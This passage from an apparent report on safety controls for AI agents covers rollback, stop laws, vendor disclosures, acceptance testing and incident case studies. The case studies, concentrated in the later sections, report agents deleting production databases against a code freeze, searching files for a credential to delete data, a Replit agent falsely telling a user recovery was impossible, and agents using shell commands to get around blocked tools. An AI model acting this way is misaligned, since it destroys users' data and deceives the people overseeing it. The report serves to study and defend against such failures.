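Staging avoids much of this trouble because the real files don't change until someone accepts the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system called YoloFS that stages every change an agent makes and shows the agent the effects of each command. Zhong and colleagues tested it on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, for example by deleting source files. Claude Code avoided the damage in one project without YoloFS, and noticed and reversed it in eight with YoloFS. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they were still staged, so the user could reject them.

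The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to spot. But YoloFS didn't hinder routine work. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the user had less than half as many interruptions with it.

Researchers have applied the same idea to actions outside the agent's own files. *Cordon* (2026) holds back external actions until it can check the whole task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back only irreversible actions. It lets reversible ones go ahead and compensates for them if the task fails. The paper reports cleaner recovery from deliberately introduced faults, provided the system had classified each action correctly.

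Some systems plan in advance how to undo their actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, SagaLLM, that plans a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. But a compensating action may not restore the original situation. A customer who received $400 by mistake may have already spent it, and charging her card again could lead to a dispute with her bank.

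An "undo" button may also restore less than a user expects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information an agent holds from the changes it has made in the world. A product that rewinds the conversation restores only the information. If the agent issued a refund in the part that was rewound, the refund has still gone out, but the agent's conversation no longer includes it.

Many agent actions can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol. Of the 203 that change something, they labeled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant, he agreed with only about half of the labels in it. Most of his corrections made the rating more severe, though, so the draft probably doesn't exaggerate the problem. In the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, full recovery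 was impossible in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. For example, a leaked password can't be made secret again.

Few researchers have worked on undoing an agent's changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered included a way to roll changes back.

For the refund agent, the possibilities look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? |
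|---|---|
| Adding a note to an account | Yes, if it keeps the earlier version and preserves later edits |
| Approving a refund that is still waiting | Yes, by cancelling it |
| Sending a refund | Only by asking for the money back or charging the customer again |
| Promising a refund in an email | No, though it can send a correction |
| Showing one customer another's records | No |

Based on the second row, a simple improvement would be for the refund service to hold every approved refund for two hours before sending it. In the earlier example, with no cap and a stop after 162 minutes, only the refunds from the first 42 minutes would have gone out, reducing the loss from $12,960 to $3,360. A three-hour hold would have prevented the loss entirely. In general, a hold of *h* minutes replaces *t* in the formula with *t* − *h*, or with zero if the hold is longer than *t*.

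Customers would hardly notice the delay, because card refunds often take days anyway. But the stop has to freeze the waiting refunds as well as end the agent. Otherwise, the refund service will go on sending them for another two hours.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may order a stop and on what evidence. No public authority can press the button itself. Like the logging rules, this duty has a delayed start and probably doesn't cover the refund agent.

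The United States has no federal law of this kind. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off access to it, suspend a particular use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident. Stan reports that Senator John Kennedy proposed a rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave control of the switch with the companies, and that Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. The same month, California's governor ordered state officials to work toward a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

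The House bill applies only to developers above certain thresholds for computing power and revenue, so it wouldn't require the subscription company to build an off switch. But it could allow the government to shut down the model the company's agent uses.

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI from around the world and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven. He also had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and they found no stop in about 80%. In cases involving agents where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was usually the technical means to carry it out.

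## How can a team get answers it can rely on?

A vendor can truthfully answer "yes, we support that" to almost every question so far and still sell the refund team a product that does none of it. A control may be off by default, cover only some of the agent's actions, or require a more expensive plan. Buyers often can't tell, because the vendor hasn't published the details.

### What "supported" can leave out

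Anthropic records what Cowork, its desktop agent, does, but exports no events until an administrator sets up a destination for them. The export is available on the Team and Enterprise plans, but transcripts of whole sessions are available only on Enterprise. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the transcript service, which is in beta, leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Transcripts of work on staff's own machines begin only on the day the company switches the service on, and Anthropic warns that earlier work can't be added later.

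Network limits can be partial too. GitHub's Copilot coding agent comes with a firewall, but the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command tool. It doesn't cover tool servers or the steps that prepare the agent's environment, so a tool server may be able to reach an address that the firewall blocks for those programs.

A control can also be on but do nothing because of a mistake in its settings. The first edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* printed an example company policy that turned on a rule allowing only approved tool servers. But the policy didn't include a list of approved servers, and without one the rule allows every server. An administrator who copied the policy would have seen the right setting in the right file, even though the rule blocked nothing.

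Even the vendor's documents can disagree. The handbook's author compared two of Anthropic's pages on the same day in November 2026 to find out when one kind of repeating task ends. According to one page, the task wakes once more about 20 minutes later, but according to the other it ends at once unless a user changes a setting. A team that needs to know whether an agent has stopped can find out only by running such a task.

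### What outsiders could confirm about 40 coding agents

Zhu and colleagues, who ran the *HarnessSecurity-Bench* trials, also surveyed 40 coding agents for the nine controls in those trials and for audit logging. Two researchers and three language models independently rated all 400 combinations of product and control, using documentation and, where available, source code. A rating stood if at least three of the five agreed, and three researchers settled the remaining 18.

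| Rating | Number out of 400 |
|---|---|
| On, with no documented way to turn it off | 32 |
| On, but a user can turn it off | 64 |
| Off until someone turns it on | 109 |
| Absent | 83 |
| Not enough evidence to tell | 112 |

The survey confirmed 205 controls. Of the 175 that protect the user, 83 were opt-in, or a little under half. The total number of opt-in controls was 109, but that slightly overstates the problem because it includes 26 auto-approve modes, which remove a safeguard and should be off by default.

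The default depends a lot on the control:

| Control | Products confirmed to have it | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 31 | 30 |
| Auto-approve | 30 | 26 |
| Permissions for outside tools | 29 | 7 |
| Audit logging | 22 | 2 |

It makes sense for read-only mode to be opt-in, since a coding agent that couldn't edit files would be little use to most customers. Logging is the most encouraging result, because it is nearly always on by default in the products that have it. But the survey confirmed logging in only 22 of the 40 products, and a log that is on by default may still leave out the amount of a refund or who approved it.

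The largest difference was between open and closed products. The raters couldn't reach a conclusion on 53.1% of the ratings for closed products, compared with 15.9% for open ones, whose code anyone can read. They couldn't tell whether any of the 13 closed products filtered for prompt injections. Some may have good filters that their vendors choose not to describe. The true gap is probably wider, because Zhu and colleagues included a closed product only if its documentation was good enough to assess. A company shopping for a support agent will mostly find closed products, so public documents will probably leave many of its questions unanswered.

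### What developers disclose about safety

The refund team's likely suppliers appear in a different survey. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents, 13 of them business platforms such as Salesforce's and ServiceNow's. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries:

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
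|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat assistants with tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only nine of the 30 agents had a documented sandbox. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run on their own had none. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once. There was no information about outside testing for 23 agents. HubSpot is a partial exception among the business platforms because it names the firm that tried to break into its agent product, but it doesn't publish the methods or results.

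Some developers publish test results for the underlying model rather than for the agent. These are a poor substitute, because the same model can overstep far more often in one product than in another. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Vendors of business platforms more often cite data security certificates. A certificate may show that the vendor protects customer records, but not whether the agent can issue a $501 refund.

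The index describes the situation on 31 December 2025, and some vendors will have published more since then. Staufer and colleagues used public information and letters from developers, and ran no tests of their own. Only four companies sent substantive corrections. Like the coding-agent survey, the index measures how much a buyer can find out by reading, so a blank entry doesn't mean the product is unsafe.

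### Asking for a fuller answer

Zhu and colleagues want vendors to publish, for every version of a product, whether each control exists, whether it is on by default, how a user can change it, and which inputs or actions it covers. They also want the product to display the settings in force. A buyer can ask for the same facts, and also ask which plan includes each control.

Suppose the refund team asks whether a product supports spending limits. A useful answer would be that an administrator on the business plan can set a daily limit, which is off by default and covers refunds made through the vendor's own payment tool but not through tools the customer adds. Because the team built its own refund service, it would then know that the vendor's limit won't apply and that its own service has to track the daily total.

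### A short acceptance test

The team can check the most important answers in the test shop, using the same plan, version and settings that it will use with real customers:

| Step | What the team does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job with the controls off, then on | Run 200 old tickets each way | The agent settles nearly as many, and the team can see which ones it lost |
| Attempt a forbidden action | Have a script request a $501 refund, another customer's record and an unlisted website | All three requests fail |
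| Read the log | Give a colleague the exported entries for one paid refund and one refused request | She can explain both without help |
| Reach a cap | Set the daily total to $100, pay one $40 refund, then request two more at the same moment | One goes through and the other goes to staff |
| Stop a task midway | Press the off switch after the agent proposes a refund but before the payment | No money moves, and the ticket appears in the staff queue |
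| Revoke a credential | Cancel the agent's key while it is working, then try the old key from another machine | Both the agent and the other machine get a refusal |

The forbidden action has to succeed with the control off, or its failure with the control on proves nothing. In the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, no attack succeeded against the coding agent gptme in read-only mode, but none had succeeded with that mode off either, so those runs couldn't show whether it worked. In the refund test, a $501 request might fail only because someone typed the wrong account number. The team should first send the same request with the limit raised to $600 and check that the payment goes through.

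Revoking access may require both cancelling the token in the provider's console and removing the connection from the agent's settings. According to the handbook, doing one does not do the other. The mock payment service can't show how the real one treats a cancelled key, so the team should repeat this step once with the real service and a $1 refund.

### How many repeats are enough

The team would learn little more from sending the refund service a $501 request 300 times than from sending it once, because the same few lines of code run each time. Different requests, such as $500.01, a negative amount, or a refund in another currency, are better tests. Repeats matter when the outcome depends on the model, which may refuse a malicious ticket nine times and accept it on the tenth.

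Suppose the agent fails in a share *p* of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is slightly high for small *n*, so this table gives the exact values:

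| Trials with no failures | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, ten clean runs can't rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. If the refund team runs 300 different ordinary tickets and finds no wrong refunds, the true rate could still be 1%, which is ten wrong refunds in a month with 1,000 requests. With the cap of $1 of model use per ticket, those 300 runs would cost at most $300, which is cheap for what the team learns. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs.

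If one of the 300 runs fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%. If the team then fixes the fault, it has to start counting again, since the earlier runs tested a different system.

The trials also have to be independent, and in published results they often aren't. With a command denylist on, three products in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues each blocked all 60 of the attacker's intended effects. Counting those as 60 independent trials suggests a failure rate of at most 5%. But each product had only 20 runs, with three effects checked in each, so a limit of 14% is more realistic. The runs also covered only two tasks, so they provide little evidence about how the products would perform on others.

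The same caution applies to the 720 failed attacks on Claude Code's auto mode. A testing firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails, the test is closer to 72 trials than to 720, and the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 4% instead of 0.4%. The refund team should therefore write many different malicious tickets before repeating any. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack the team thought of, and a real attacker will look for others.

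A small test can easily miss a serious weakness. The same firm found that 5.83% of its attacks succeeded against OpenAI's Codex in Auto-review mode, in a version that OpenAI has since replaced. At that rate, a team that tried 20 independent attacks would have about a 30% chance of seeing none succeed.

Chance also affects the comparison of useful work. If the agent settles 90% of 200 tickets, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a two-point drop after the team turns on a control may be due to chance. Running the same tickets with and without the control helps, because the team can read the ones whose outcome changed and see whether the control was responsible.

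### When a default changes

An answer can be correct when the team writes it down and wrong a month later. In July 2026, a company using Claude Code on a Team plan could have recorded that the agent asks a person before running most commands. By the middle of August that was no longer true of new sessions, unless the company had fixed the setting itself:

| When | What changed |
|---|---|
| At launch | Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* offered the mode as an opt-in preview for Team users |
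| 7 August 2026 | Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default |
| 14 August 2026 | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode |
| Late October 2026 | Anthropic planned to extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans |
| Version 2.1.283 onwards | Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |

For a while, colleagues on different plans could get different defaults from the same product. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation listed auto mode as the default on a Team plan and manual approval as the default on an Enterprise plan. Scripts that run the agent unattended followed different rules, which later versions also changed.

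The change may well have made many users safer, since in Anthropic's study the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But a company that had promised its customers human approval would have broken that promise, even if it hadn't changed any settings.

Pinning a setting means choosing it explicitly, so that a new default doesn't replace it. When Anthropic changed a default in August, companies that wanted manual approval kept it only if they had pinned it. The refund team should therefore pin every setting it depends on, even when the default is already what it wants.

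A pinned default is weaker than a ban. In Claude Code, it sets the mode a session starts in, but a developer can choose another mode at launch or switch during the session. To rule out auto mode, an administrator has to disable it with a separate setting. Before version 2.1.251, disabling it didn't affect sessions already running in auto mode.

The team can also stay on one version of any software it runs itself, but it will miss security fixes while it does. A sensible compromise is to try each update in the test shop and install it once the acceptance test passes. This won't catch changes on the vendor's servers. For example, Anthropic can switch auto mode off from its side, and new sessions then start with manual approval.

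The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* shows how quickly such products can change. Between its August and November editions, Claude Code went from version 2.1.241 to 2.1.322, and its documentation gained 41 pages and lost 29. The handbook recommends rechecking its contents every quarter, including whether rules that used to block an action still do.

Quarterly checks alone are too slow, because Anthropic announced its August change only a week ahead. The scripted parts of the acceptance test take seconds, so the refund team can run them every night and after every update. The team should repeat the longer runs with the model each quarter and whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the plan. For each answer, it should record the date, the version, the setting and the result of the test that confirmed it. If the nightly $501 request succeeds in the test shop, the script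 should alert whoever is on call and send new tickets to staff until someone finds out why.

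## Do good answers prevent incidents?

The refund team can use its acceptance test to check whether its answers are true, but there is little evidence on whether features with good answers do less harm. The best-documented incidents do involve the kinds of problems the questions cover. In the first three cases below, an agent did damage during ordinary work, with no attacker involved, and someone had been wrong about what the agent could reach.

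### Replit's agent and the live database

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

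The agent had been getting empty results from its database queries before it ran the destructive commands. It could damage live data because the app used a single database for both development and real use, a setup SaaStr says its team had never imagined. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025).

Asking about confinement, specifically whether the agent could change live data during development, would have exposed the weakness. Lemkin could have checked by adding a made-up company in the preview and looking for it in the live app. He could also have asked what enforced the freeze. Nothing did, so the agent could still make changes despite his written warnings.

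In a post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating development from production databases, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's documentation, the separation also isn't automatic for customers with an older type of development database, who have to turn on the production database themselves when they publish.

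### PocketOS and a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its production database. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. It happened in four steps:

1. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match.
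2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It went looking for a key that would let it do so, and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway one deletion request. Railway's API, the interface through which programs give it commands, deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete anything. The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked, but a deletion request to Railway isn't a git command, so on a strict reading the rule didn't cover it.

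The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules, and Railway for tokens that nobody could restrict and backups stored on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab disputed part of this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says narrower tokens existed, though Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. He adds that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

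Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. If PocketOS had asked whether it could undo a deletion, Railway could truthfully have said yes, but that answer would have been wrong for the API, which the agent used. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay. It has also delayed the deletion of backups and says it will make the scope of each token clearer.

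The most useful question for PocketOS would have been which credentials the agent could read and what each one allowed. But Crane would probably have answered that the token was for web domains. He would have had to try it on a disposable volume to find his mistake.

### Amazon's Kiro and a disputed cause

In December 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had an interruption to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

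Amazon acknowledges the outage but rejects the explanation, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role. It says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

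The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, though the newspaper had quoted the company as saying that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service.

Both accounts raise the same two questions: what the agent can do with its operator's permissions, and who has to approve a change to a live system. Amazon has since addressed the second by requiring peer review for production access.

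### A mass deletion that a classifier blocked

Anthropic describes three harmful actions inside the company that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode stopped. In the most serious case, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have brought down training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

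In another session, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, but the agent chose a role with full control over the cloud account. After each block, the agent found a safer way or consulted the user.

The safeguard worked in these examples, but the agent's access looks no more restricted than in the cases that went wrong. The agent could evidently reach the whole group of pods. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study, and Anthropic doesn't mention anything else that would have stopped the deletions. Asking about access before the session would have exposed that weakness.

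Anthropic chose these examples to support a change to its product and gives no dates or logs, so outsiders can't check them. It doesn't say whether it narrowed the agent's access afterwards. Its recent changes to auto mode do include a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company.

### The cases against the questions

| Question | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro | Anthropic |
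|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the agent confined? | No, it could change live data during development | No, it could read a token for the whole account | No, it had its operator's permissions | Apparently not, since it could reach about 2,000 pods |
| Did software enforce the limit on risky actions? | No, the freeze was an instruction | No, the rule was an instruction | Amazon says the settings were wrong | Yes, through the classifier |
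| Who had to approve? | Nobody | Railway's API required no confirmation | No second person | The classifier, which refused |
| Was there a reliable record? | The agent's own account was wrong | Yes, the exact request survived | Amazon wrote an internal review | Anthropic knows what the agent attempted |
| Could the company undo the damage? | Yes, though the agent denied it | Not through the API, but Railway recovered the data | The service returned after 13 hours | There was none |

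Asking about access would have found a weakness in every column. But asking wouldn't have been enough to prevent the three failures, because the people involved already had an answer, and it was wrong. Lemkin's team assumed it had two databases, Crane thought his token only managed domains, and Amazon's engineer had more permissions than expected. A team could make the same mistake if it writes down what it believes about access without trying a forbidden action.

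The cases are much less informative about caps and off switches. PocketOS lost its database in a single request, so a cap that allowed even one action would not have prevented the loss, and nobody could have switched the agent off in time. Being able to stop an agent matters more when harm builds up over minutes or hours, as it could have when OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September.

### Collections of agent failures

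Larger collections better show whether such cases are typical. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, began with 16,586 issues users had posted on GitHub about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. They rated 326 of them high or critical in severity.

The most common kinds match the questions fairly closely. The counts overlap because one incident can involve several failures:

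| What the agent did | Incidents | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | Does software enforce the rule? |
| Destroyed data or code without permission | 134 | Can the team undo it? |
| Got around an access limit | 100 | Is the agent confined? |
| Claimed without evidence to have done something | 86 | Is there a record the agent didn't write? |
| Exposed secrets | 44 | Which credentials can it read? |
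| Bought far more computing power than the task needed | 2 | Is there a cap on spending? |

In one of the two spending incidents, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill, for work that should have cost about $30. There was no spending cap, and a cap of $50 would have caught the problem in the first month.

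*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines causes in more detail. Of its 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws. The model's mistakes were a factor in 168 reports, and failures in the harness were a factor in 218. In 147 reports, a guardrail existed but failed.

The usual reason was a gap in the guardrail's coverage. In 77 reports, the agent used a shell command to do something the harness had blocked or restricted in its built-in tools. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with the reading tool could print it from the command line. In 41 reports, the sandbox contributed to the incident by blocking legitimate work or leaving valuable files exposed. One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

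In 28 reports, the harness dropped the user's instruction when it shortened a long session to save space. Even a better model can't follow a rule that is no longer in its context, so these reports are direct evidence for enforcing important rules in software. They are weaker evidence that good answers prevent incidents, because the makers of many of these products could have answered "yes" when asked about guardrails.

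*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 17 kinds of public source. Of these, 92 involved no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test, are attacks, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database while fixing a mismatched credential. The refund team's tests should therefore include ordinary tickets on which something breaks, such as a missing account record or an expired key.

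The registry shows less harm when agents need human approval, but this is weak evidence that approval prevents harm, because the difference mostly reflects how each event became public. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% where the agent needed approval for its important actions and in 54% where it was fully autonomous. Of the 25 records with approval, 23 came from researchers who had found or demonstrated a flaw, usually without harming anyone, and the other two both involved harm.

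Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this by giving every group the same mix of sources. If *w*ₛ is the share of source type *s* in the whole registry, and *p*ₛ is the share of a group's records from that source that involved harm, then the adjusted figure is:

adjusted share = Σₛ *w*ₛ × *p*ₛ

They made the adjustment on all 487 records, a broader set than the one behind the unadjusted figures:

| How independently the system acted | Unadjusted share with real harm | Adjusted share |
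|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 8% | 42% |
| Needed approval | 8% | 41% |
| Partly autonomous | 24% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 54% | 45% |

Most of the pattern disappears after adjustment. The adjusted figures aren't reliable either, because the one for systems with approval depends on very few real incidents. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to judge how well any control works, and 390 of its records don't show whether a control held. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

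### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of coding sessions comes closer to a test, because it includes sessions in which nothing serious happened. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

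The rates of serious unrequested harm mentioned earlier, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, come from these grades. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. The difference per action may be even larger, because auto mode lets the agent work longer and so gives it more chances to do damage in each session.

But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The rate of detected harm across all sessions depends on both:

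P(flagged and harmful) = P(flagged) × P(harmful, given flagged)

Anthropic published only the last term. If its systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have the higher rate overall. These invented numbers show how:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

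There's no particular reason to think that Anthropic flagged them so unevenly, and its tester study also favours the classifier, but the company could settle the question by publishing the totals. It also doesn't report how often people agreed with the grading model, or how many sessions were graded, which outsiders would need to calculate a margin of error.

The users also chose their own mode, so those who turned on auto mode may have been more careful than average and done safer work. Sessions from accounts that declined to share data are missing, and those accounts may include companies with the most sensitive systems.

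### What incident reports leave out

Every case above has a known cause, so it's easy to find a matching question in hindsight, especially in a list as long as this report's. A fairer test would give reviewers the settings and documentation of many products from before any incident and ask them to predict which would fail.

The collections also leave out nearly all the deployments that went well. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of companies give their agents too much access, and that this has no effect on the risk. The chance that three incidents picked at random would all involve too much access is then:

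0.9³ ≈ 73%

The access question is probably useful, because the agents couldn't have deleted those systems without access. But the three failures would look much the same even if the question were useless, so we can't tell from the number how much risk a company removes by answering it well.

Successful safeguards are hard to find in the public record. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws 695 incidents from two public databases of cases that caused harm or controversy, and an action that a safeguard blocks usually causes neither. Companies have some records of blocked actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a refusal by Claude Code's classifier, but classifiers also block safe actions, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that an accident was prevented.

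Failures can also go unrecorded, or be recorded without any mention of AI. Fortune (2026) relays reports that an internal Amazon document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI wasn't the cause. An outsider can't tell whether the deletion hid a cause or corrected a mistake, so a researcher counting AI incidents would have to choose which account to accept.

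### The objection that these are old failures

Amazon's statement is also the clearest version of a broader objection, which is that the incidents show the need for ordinary access control, and a team that already practises it has little need for questions about agents. Engineers shared databases between testing and production, and left powerful tokens in files, long before there were AI agents. People delete the wrong systems too. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

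Much of this is right. All three companies responded with familiar measures, such as separate databases, delayed deletion and peer review. If misconfigured access caused the Kiro outage, as Amazon says, that is a reason to check what an agent can access before building on the agent.

But an old weakness can become more dangerous when an agent finds it. For years, Railway had let programs delete volumes with a single request, and Abdelwahab notes that deployment scripts relied on its API working this way. A script deletes what its programmer told it to delete, whereas the PocketOS agent decided from its own interpretation of a task that a deletion would help, and searched the files for a key. Abdelwahab adds that agents work faster than people, often don't understand well how far the damage could spread, and tend to continue after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help.

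Railway had its own reasons to emphasise what the agent did, but searching for a way to finish a job does differ from following a fixed script. That difference changes what counts as adequate access control. A token in a forgotten file might be a small risk when only two engineers can read it and both know not to misuse it, but it's a much larger risk on a machine where an agent reads files all day. The size of the increase is unknown because nobody has published comparable accident rates for agents and people doing the same work.

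### A study that would settle the matter

The most convincing study would assign safety controls to customers at random. A vendor could give some customers an agent with narrow credentials and a delay on deletions, give others its usual settings, and count cases of serious harm in both groups. The counts should come from the affected databases and payment services, because the agent's account may be wrong. The people grading each case shouldn't know which settings the customer had. The researchers would also need to measure how much work the agents completed, since controls that keep an agent from working would also reduce harm.

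Serious incidents are probably rare, so the groups would have to be large. With equal groups, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of customers needed in each group is roughly:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of customers who have an incident during the study. If good controls cut that share from 2% to 1%, the study needs about 2,300 customers in each group. If the study also counts near misses, and these fall from 20% to 10% of customers, about 200 in each group would be enough. No single company that buys agents could run the larger study, but the big vendors could.

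Anthropic may already have data for a rougher test. When auto mode became the default on the Team plan in August, Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. Anthropic could compare the change in the rate of serious harm on the two plans, counting every session and keeping each customer in its original group. Few customers chose the timing of the change, so this would remove much of the self-selection. Some would remain, because Enterprise customers differ from Team customers and some Team customers had pinned their own setting. The comparison would also test only the question about who approves risky actions.

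To test the whole list, researchers could recruit several hundred companies that are about to launch an agent, grade each company's answers, check a sample of the answers by trying forbidden actions, and follow the companies for a year. Companies with good answers probably also have better engineers, so researchers would have to compare similar companies doing similar work. They would also need access to incidents that the companies never made public.

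Dhuri's small test of a rules file is a useful model for some of this, and its mistakes are also instructive. Dhuri based every verdict on records the agents couldn't change, and published the departures from the plan along with the results. But besides the script error with the gate, one person did all the grading, and the test software left four companies' access keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, though no agent used another company's key. A larger study should have someone outside the team test the boundaries before the first run.
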